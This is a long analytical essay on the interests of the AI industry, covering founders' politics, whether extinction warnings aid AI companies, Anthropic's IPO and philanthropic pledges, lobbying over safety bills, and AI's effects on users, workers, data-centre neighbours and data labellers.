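Broockman and colleagues used an experiment to try to separate founders' principles from their interests. They asked half the respondents whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to charge more on holidays. If founders were only defending their own industry, they should have judged the florists more harshly. Instead, 93% called Uber's pricing fair and 96% called the florists' pricing fair, while most Democrats and most Republicans in the public considered the florists' pricing unfair. Founders were also almost as keen to weaken public-sector unions, which few of them ever have to deal with, as private-sector ones.

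These results make simple self-interest a less likely explanation, but they don't rule out a broader kind of self-interest. A belief that businesses should be free to set prices and dismiss staff benefits anyone who owns a business, and people who profit from it have little reason to question it. Crary argues that a class interest can operate without anyone being aware of it, so showing that founders sincerely believe in markets doesn't refute her. Founders' support for higher taxes on themselves is better evidence against her, but they expressed it in a survey, where it cost them nothing. Their actions when a tax proposal reaches the ballot would be more revealing.

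People can have unusual values without being self-interested. Effective altruists, for example, would spend about a quarter of their movement's resources on animals, an unusual priority that earns them nothing. Conversely, the chief executive of an AI company and a call-centre worker could have identical values and still want different AI policies, because the executive owns shares in the company and the worker could lose a job to its product.

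## Whether warnings of extinction help or hinder AI companies

AI executives have helped spread the fear of extinction that most Americans now report in polls, and some critics think the executives profit from it. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The editors argued that such talk encouraged investment in AI, weakened calls for regulation and let a few technology executives dominate the debate. Other critics suspect companies of wanting strict safety laws because small rivals couldn't afford to obey them.

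These complaints imply different predictions. If the warnings work as advertising, companies should issue more of them when they need money, and investors should respond by paying more. If the warnings distract people, those who hear them should care less about the harm AI already does, and donors and politicians should neglect it. If companies want laws that shut out rivals, they should lobby for strict ones. A $10 million safety audit would be a small expense for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but it would bankrupt a start-up with $5 million.

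### Headlines about doomsday

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the main test of the distraction claim. The two political scientists ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

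Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present problems such as bias, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in the same tone. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

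Reading headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected views of AI's immediate harms. If the headlines distracted people from those harms, the effect would be negative.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
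| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested, only the 0.18 in the first study was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42 in the second, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed the usual threshold and didn't reappear in the larger third study. After reading about extinction, participants still considered bias, misinformation and job losses more pressing problems.

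The experiments are good evidence that a scary headline doesn't make people stop worrying about deepfakes. But reading five headlines is very different from hearing about doomsday for years. Survey respondents can also rate every problem as serious, whereas a Senate committee has to choose which hearings to hold. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

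### Grants, fellowships and laws

The argument that extinction warnings distract institutions rests mostly on evidence about money and access. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the German research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy also paid for a fellowship that placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy over the next two years through a series of meetings called Insight Forums.

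*DC vs. Silicon Valley* reports the same complaint from researchers in Washington, who said that donors close to OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to distract politicians from racial and gender bias, privacy and copyright. One biosecurity researcher called the donors' influence "an epic infiltration", but wouldn't be named for fear of their reaction.

This shows that the donors had influence, but warnings of extinction were a distraction only if present harms received less attention because of them. If Moskovitz and Tuna hadn't spent the $336 million on AI safety, they might have spent it on malaria nets rather than on AI's present harms. The Insight Forums are also a poor example of distraction, because only one of the nine dealt with doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

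Laws test the claim better than grants do, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, conclude that laws give it little support. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but Newsom's decisions on the bills are public record.

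Müller and Spielkamp also argue that focusing on the far future suits companies because it costs them nothing now. They reason that if AI stays under control, profits continue, and if it doesn't, lost profits won't matter because no one will be alive. This fairly describes research grants, but it wouldn't apply to a law that let officials block a dangerous model, because the company could lose revenue the day officials used it.

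### Danger as a selling point

Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, the year AI company heads signed the statement on extinction. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both, because it excited investors and alarmed researchers at the same time. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. The comparison is imperfect because the abilities that would let an AI outwit humanity would presumably also make it very useful for office work, while the harm cigarettes do doesn't make them a better product.

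Anthropic's share sale gives some support to the claim that such warnings work as advertising. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of warning about "recursive self-improvement", AI systems building better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so that warning isn't marketing in itself. But the capability that Anthropic says might escape human control is also a reason to buy its shares. This doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, since a technology can be both lucrative and dangerous.

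Warnings from people who lose money by giving them are harder to explain as advertising. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were racing towards a superintelligence that might kill everyone. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that he left two months before his shares vested and wrote that it was "not a marketing stunt". Goertzel, who wants to build AGI himself, accepts that Coxon's fear was heartfelt but says he held it before he joined the industry and that effective altruists helped him publicise it. Even if this is true, the campaign was directed against the companies.

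Coxon was not alone. Pirate Wires (2026), an outlet hostile to effective altruism, reports that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their companies down. Many of them stood to become rich when the companies went public. A slowdown that bound every company might not have hurt their shares much, but employees trying to raise the share price would be unlikely to ask for one.

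### Strict laws and weak ones

Companies have sometimes asked for strict rules. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models, a proposal that a company trying to keep out rivals might make. But the next year OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, saying in part that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. California's later safety law, SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is poorly suited to shutting out start-ups.

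The industry's political spending is also hard to reconcile with a plan to profit from strict laws. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political network with over $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. It soon targeted Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Companies evidently see their interests differently, but investors who thought fear of extinction helped their business would have little reason to spend so much opposing the laws it inspires.

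The Trump administration has not treated the warnings as helpful to the industry either. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes officials attacking effective altruism in September 2026 to discredit worries about AI before they became law. The administration feared falling behind China and feared that a slowdown would bring down share prices. Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown despite warnings from Altman and Amodei. In the same month, Palantir executive Shyam Sankar used *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* to accuse effective altruists of trying to restrict the public's access to AI. Sankar also had an interest in the dispute, since Palantir sells AI software to the armed forces.

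The best evidence of self-serving lobbying concerns a weak draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. But if a company could choose its own evaluator, it might not rehire one that reported trouble.

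The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act already before Congress, and thinks it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. On this view, Anthropic had put its commercial interests ahead of its concern for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, finds the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but doubts that it would be better than no new law, because it would replace so much state law.

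Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, replied that the draft turned policies the company had already published into legal language, at policymakers' request, and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes this reply. Mowshowitz answers that people circulate a bill to show what they are asking for, so a weak draft becomes the starting point for compromise. Anthropic then promised to rewrite the part on state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

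Regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself, can produce strict rules that keep out competitors or weak national rules that protect the whole industry from stricter ones. The leaked draft fits the second pattern. Warnings about extinction may have helped Anthropic here, because a company known for worrying about safety is more likely to be asked how to regulate AI.

### Safety advocates against Anthropic

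By November, many of the people most worried about extinction were campaigning against Anthropic. The day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says Anthropic uses "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while racing to build self-improving AI. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports that about 430 people had signed by the next evening. They included Hendrycks, Tegmark and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute. Torres and the accelerationist Verdon also signed.

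On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The protest suggests that warnings of extinction do not reliably help AI companies, since the people who believe them most strongly would otherwise be unlikely to protest outside one.

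Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that humanists should lead the effort to stop the AI industry, because effective altruists are too entangled with it and too willing to let AI take charge. The movement's major donors were early investors in Anthropic, and people move between its institutions and the company. Joe Carlsmith, for example, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led research into the risks of advanced AI, then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

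These ties create a conflict of interest even if everyone involved is sincere. Suppose a charity that evaluates AI models expects large donations from Anthropic's shareholders. A report that led the government to block a model could reduce the value of those donations, and the charity's staff would know it. They might publish the report anyway, but outsiders would have reason to wonder whether they had avoided writing others. But working in the industry didn't stop Coxon, Adler or the 1,200 employees from criticising it, and some of them knew things about the companies that no outsider could.

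Employees take a risk when they share what they know. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says that talking to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, was part of the job, but that OpenAI objected to how it was done. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

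Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which account is right without seeing the messages to METR and the rules in force at the time. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an outside body check its safety. That would be strong evidence that the company puts its own interests first. It would also count against the idea that warnings are good publicity, because a company that profits from frightening people has no reason to silence the staff whose warnings frighten people most.

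### Beliefs and commercial pressure

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Helen Toner, a director who voted for the dismissal, had worked at Open Philanthropy. She later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. A law firm hired to review the affair concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, rather than concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work, although the crisis is often described as a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it.

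Fear of extinction may have had less to do with the dismissal than people usually say. Directors who worried about safety had a particular reason to want a chief executive they could believe, but directors of any company would object to being misled.

Commercial pressure explains more about how the crisis ended. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Many were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt while Altman was gone. Some may simply have admired him or resented directors who barely explained themselves. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it could not run a company whose staff and main investor wanted him back, and he returned within five days.

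Anthropic is a harder case because its founders' beliefs and its commercial interests often favor the same decisions. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable might want the most careful company to build it first, but someone who wants to get rich would also want Anthropic to be first. One has to look at decisions where safety and profit conflict to tell the two motives apart.

Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did. According to the Center for AI Safety, it dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Someone who believes the extinction warnings could defend the change, because stopping would achieve little if less careful companies carried on. But this competition was foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep gives the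 public little protection. Mowshowitz, who is often a harsh critic of Anthropic, does credit it with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifice.

Anthropic defends itself by saying it has created a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants to show that careful development can succeed commercially, and to get AI companies to compete on safety. This has happened to some extent. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first policy on when to add safeguards or pause, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year.

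Companies can also copy each other in weakening safeguards. In the 2025 version of its policy, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If every company reserves the same right, the least careful one could set the standard for all. Competing on safety also works only if customers or investors can tell which company is safer, and most have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

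Commercial pressure can change the prevailing views in a company by changing who works there, even if no one changes their mind. As Anthropic grew into a public company worth about $1 trillion, it had to hire many people from outside the AI safety community, and former employees told Nolan that it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Employees who decide that the company should stop building are likely to resign, as Coxon did, while those who think the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead have good reason to stay. After enough years, its leaders could all sincerely believe that it should keep building.

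## Who has gained and who has paid so far

Building AI has made Anthropic's leaders very rich, though that doesn't show they built it for the money. Researchers can't easily observe motives, but they can measure who now has more money, time or work, and who pays higher bills. Many claims about AI's benefits are about the future. Even a share price is mostly a forecast of profits, and a cure that AI might discover hasn't helped any patients yet.

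### Owners and staff

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each. According to Anthropic (2026), the initial public offering raised about $93.5 billion, the most ever. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Existing shareholders sold less than $2 billion worth, so nearly all the cash went to the company, and they still held most of their gains as shares.

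The IPO price of $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", counting shares that staff and others have a right to receive later (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The shares closed their first day at $97.17. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a lower value of $1.3 trillion at that higher price, apparently because it leaves those extra shares out. Five days after their debut, the shares fell below $83 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). They soon recovered, and on 3 December they hit a record of about $119, which valued the company at $1.57 trillion without the extra shares, according to a brief Chinese report (每日经济新闻, 2026, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*).

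Prices swing like this when most of a company's expected profits are years away. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Investors who paid $83 were paying about 46 times annual revenue at that rate.

Anthropic's seven founders own about 240 million shares each, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. At the listing price, each stake was worth about $20 billion. Google has gained more than the founders. Fortune (2026) valued its stake of roughly 14% at $135 billion in June, when the founders' shares were worth $99 billion in total. Many ordinary savers own a little of Google through their pensions, so they gained too, but not much, because the richest tenth of American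 households own almost nine-tenths of the shares that households hold.

### What the pledges require

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropy. Amodei, who announced the pledge in January, wrote that he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The company has also put shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The value of both commitments depends on the share price.

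| Share price | Founders' shares | 80% pledge | Public Benefit Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $59 (last private price) | $99 billion | $79 billion | $50 billion |
| $83 (listing) | $140 billion | $112 billion | $70 billion |
| About $119 (3 December) | $201 billion | $161 billion | $101 billion |

A founder who honoured the pledge at the listing price would still have about $4 billion.

The founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Canelakes quotes the company's filing with regulators, which describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing, amounts and recipients open. The founders also can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the listing.

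Even a founder who gives away the full 80% might not help anyone for a long time. A working charity can spend a gift at once, and an American private foundation has to pay out roughly 5% of its assets a year. But a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants, has no deadline for paying out the money, although the donor can't take it back. A founder could therefore fulfill the pledge in 2027 by putting the money in such a fund, then wait until 2047 to recommend the first grant.

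The Public Benefit Fund is a firmer commitment, because Anthropic has already contributed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the fully diluted total. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half. Canelakes puts the first threshold at about $124.50 a share, less than 5% above the record price. The fund could make large donations to charities or directly pay groups such as workers who lose out to AI. But the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so Anthropic controls it, and it hasn't said when payments will start.

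Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, places the announcement in the context of growing public hostility to AI, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to be generous. A malaria net works equally well whatever the donor's motive, but a company that gives to improve its reputation may stop when it no longer needs to.

Anthropic's staff have also promised donations. About half take part in a scheme in which the company matches donated shares, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. TechCrunch estimated that they had pledged $23 billion, which would bring $53 billion in matching shares. Most staff can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Far less had reached charities by late November. Anthropic had committed $50 million to non-profits around San Francisco, and the first $500,000 had gone to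 a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes.

Anthropic's founders could give away the money they have promised without giving up control of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the founders' joint company 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, although a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Sataua explains that founders keep a say in how the special share is voted as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they owned at the listing. Crary's complaint that philanthropy lets rich people keep their companies fits this case well, even though the founders have promised far more of their wealth than most billionaires.

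### The OpenAI Foundation

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26% of the business, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27%, and staff and other investors held the rest. The Foundation can receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It said it would first commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

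No founder can revoke this stake, since the Foundation already owns it. It is less clear whether the public got a good deal. Previously, investors' returns were capped, at up to 100 times their investment for the earliest, and the non-profit owned any profits above the cap. The new arrangement has no cap. A 26% stake is probably worth more than a claim on profits above a very high cap if OpenAI becomes an ordinary successful company, but if AI produces the enormous wealth that Altman has predicted, the non-profit may have given up most of it.

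The Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 non-profits in its first round of grants, in December 2025. That is about 0.03% of what its stake was worth.

### The dispute over philanthropy

Supporters of large-scale giving point to how much it could do for the poor. Singer told the Associated Press, "This is a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" (*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, AsiaOne, 2026). At $4,000 a life, 1% of the founders' pledge at the listing price would save 280,000 people. The other 99% wouldn't save lives as cheaply, because donors would run out of places that need bed nets, but it could still do good in other ways. Moskovitz and Tuna's Coefficient Giving has already directed more than $8 billion since 2014, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends charities that help poor people cheaply, to $1 billion. The couple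 moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit so that they wouldn't profit from them.

Donors still choose the causes, and neither a mother in Malawi nor an American call-centre worker has a say. Anthropic's donors could follow Singer or fund AI safety, animal welfare or a university. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one founder plans to give to a savings scheme for American children. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects much of the new money to follow effective altruist priorities.

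The philosopher Kathleen Stock doubts the donors' judgement as well as their right to choose. In *Effective Altruism's big payday* (2026), she argues that utilitarians can easily persuade themselves that self-serving acts are for the general good, such as buying a mansion to win over other rich donors. Bankman-Fried's career makes this hard to dismiss. But people of every moral outlook find excuses to live comfortably, and a utilitarian who has publicly promised to donate 80% has at least given critics a figure to check.

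If the founders sold $112 billion of shares that had cost them almost nothing, they would owe the federal government around $27 billion at the top rate on investment gains. They owe nothing on shares they donate to charity, so the public contributes to these gifts without choosing the causes, as Crary complained. Donors can reply that they might otherwise have kept the shares and paid no tax either, since American law charges the tax only when someone sells.

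People outside the United States may benefit more when donors decide how to spend the money than when American voters do. Foreign aid was only about 1% of federal spending even before the deep cuts of 2025, so very little of that $27 billion would have bought malaria nets if it had been collected as tax. Someone who cares most about global poverty therefore has reason to prefer a well-chosen gift to a tax, but someone who objects to a few people having so much power has reason to prefer the tax, even if the gift would save more lives.

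The money both sides are arguing over may never be given away. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank that favours higher taxes on the rich, reported in *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) that 32 of the Americans who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 were still billionaires, and that their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation. Most had gained wealth faster than they gave it away. The same could happen to Anthropic's founders if the company's share price soars, though they pledged a proportion of their stakes rather than a fixed sum.

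### Users

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated what generative AI is worth to its users by asking Americans how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was $98, or $97 billion a year across about 82 million adult users, compared with roughly $7 billion in revenue for the leading companies. If the estimate is right, users got more than 90% of the value, much as Andreessen would expect.

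The estimate has two weaknesses. First, investors were covering the companies' losses, so users paid less than the product cost to provide and may have to pay more later. Second, some people might demand money to give up AI only because everyone else has it. A student whose classmates all use a chatbot could want $98 to stop using one and still prefer that none of them had it.

Scientists also say they benefit. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. A biologist who uses AI to think of more experiments still has to run them in the laboratory. Amodei expected this kind of bottleneck.

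People can misjudge how much time they save. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI coding tools are now far better than the ones they used, so the result is weak evidence about programming today. But it is still a reason to treat the survey's seven hours as an opinion, especially because one of the organisations behind the survey sells AI.

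The evidence on tutoring is better because researchers decided at random who got the tutor, but the trials disagree. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move an average student ahead of about 60% of the class, and it was more than students there typically learn in a year. The strongest students gained most.

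*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) reports only small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools from Khan Academy, a maths practice website, with an AI tutor added. The gains were similar to those from the website alone because students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same courses at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

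Giving students the tutors caused these effects, both good and bad. The results may have differed because people used the tutors differently. Teachers ran the lessons in Sierra Leone, while a student working alone can ask a tutor for the answer and learn nothing. This explanation is a guess, because the trials also differed in the students' ages, the software and what else the schools offered.

### Workers

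The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap comes from hires that employers never made, which layoff counts would not include.

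The report names AI as a possible cause but doesn't show that it is the main one. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could not do most office jobs. Interest rates had risen sharply, and technology firms were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic. AI could explain more of the gap in 2026 than it did at the start, but a single total for the whole period can't show whether it does.

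Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used payroll records covering millions of Americans to compare workers within the same firms and isolate AI's effect. It found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs saw no similar decline. A firm-wide problem such as high interest rates should have affected both kinds of job, so AI is a more likely explanation, though firms might also have been cutting junior programmers for other reasons.

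*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to records of their pay and hours, and found almost no effect from AI on either up to 2024. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time, but only a small fraction of that became higher pay. Denmark's strong unions may have protected workers, and AI has improved greatly since then, so the study is a poor guide to 2026. But it does show that workers can become more productive without earning more, as Acemoglu and Johnson warned.

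The clearest evidence of what AI can do comes from call centres. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports that when a software company gradually introduced an AI assistant to 5,172 support agents, those who had it solved about 15% more problems an hour, and newer agents gained most. But unless the number of customer problems rises by as much, the company needs fewer agents.

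Global call-centre employment is 5.3% below its peak of December 2023, after more than a decade of growth, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). The fall began in rich countries as AI chatbots spread, which is consistent with chatbots causing it but doesn't prove that they did. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The Philippines may be an exception to the decline so far. Its industry association says that contact centres and similar firms there added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* in The Straits Times.

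### People near data centres

The best evidence on electricity bills comes from PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people between New Jersey and Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, and customers eventually bear the cost. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, recalculated the last three auctions of 2024 and 2025 without the demand from data centres, and attributed $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total to that demand. Spread over everyone in the region, that is about $115 per person a year for three years, though businesses will pay some of it.

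These charges are for all data centres, including those that stream films, and much of the demand is PJM's forecast for centres that companies have not yet built. If some never open, customers will have paid for power plants they didn't need.

Data centres don't always raise bills. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025), Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall in the states where demand grew most. A grid has large fixed costs, so a big new customer can reduce everyone else's share of them while there is power to spare. Once demand exceeds supply, as in PJM, the price rises for everybody. Regulators can protect households by making data centres pay for the plants and power lines they need, and some American states have begun to do this.

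American data centres use a small share of the country's water. A 2024 report by the same laboratory estimated that they used 66 billion litres on site in 2023, less than the country's public water systems supply in half a day. Generating their electricity used about 12 times as much. But water shortages are local, and Bloomberg's *AI Is Draining Water From Areas That Need It Most* (2025) found that about two-thirds of the data centres built or planned since 2022 were in places where water was already scarce. Operators can use cooling systems that evaporate much less water, but these usually need more electricity, so saving a town's water may raise its power bills.

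Some neighbours also breathe worse air. In Memphis, Musk's company xAI powered a data centre with gas turbines before it had an air permit for them, arguing that temporary turbines didn't need one. The county approved 15 of them in July 2025. The turbines stand near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution. Nobody has measured how much they have harmed residents' health. Musk presumably didn't mean to harm anyone there, but residents bear the risk whether or not they use his chatbot. Risks like these help explain why voters have turned against data centres in local ballots.

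### Data workers and poorer countries

AI companies rely on people who label images, grade chatbots' answers and read violent or abusive text so that models can learn to avoid it. In 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that Kenyans doing this work for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. The lowest wage was slightly below the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi, though the work included reading descriptions of child abuse.

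Later evidence suggests the problem is wider than one contract. For *Scroll. Click. Suffer.* (2025), the labour rights group Equidem interviewed 113 data labellers and content moderators, mainly in Africa and Latin America, and many described trauma, insecure contracts and fear of speaking out. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), a survey of 160 US data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity, found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Campaigners chose whom to approach for both studies, so neither sample represents the whole industry.

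Some data workers are paid very well. As models have improved, companies have begun paying doctors, lawyers and programmers to write harder problems for the models. The recruiting firm Mercor said in October 2025 that it paid contractors an average of $85 an hour. Most people who labelled images for $2 an hour can't move into that work, and AI now does some of the simple labelling.

A job can leave someone better off than unemployment and still give them a tiny share of what they helped to make. A company can defend low wages by saying that workers took the jobs because their alternatives were worse. This may be true, and closing the Nairobi office would have hurt many of the people who worked there. But OpenAI could still benefit from Kenyans' poverty without anyone at the company wanting them to be poor.

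People in poorer countries also gain from using AI, although less so far than people in rich ones. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that by May 2025 use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, from a much lower base. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 found that a country with 1% higher income per person used Claude about 0.7% more per person. A free chatbot is most valuable to someone who can't afford a lawyer or a tutor, but it requires a phone, a connection and reliable electricity, and many of the people who would benefit most don't have them.

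## Arguments over who should decide

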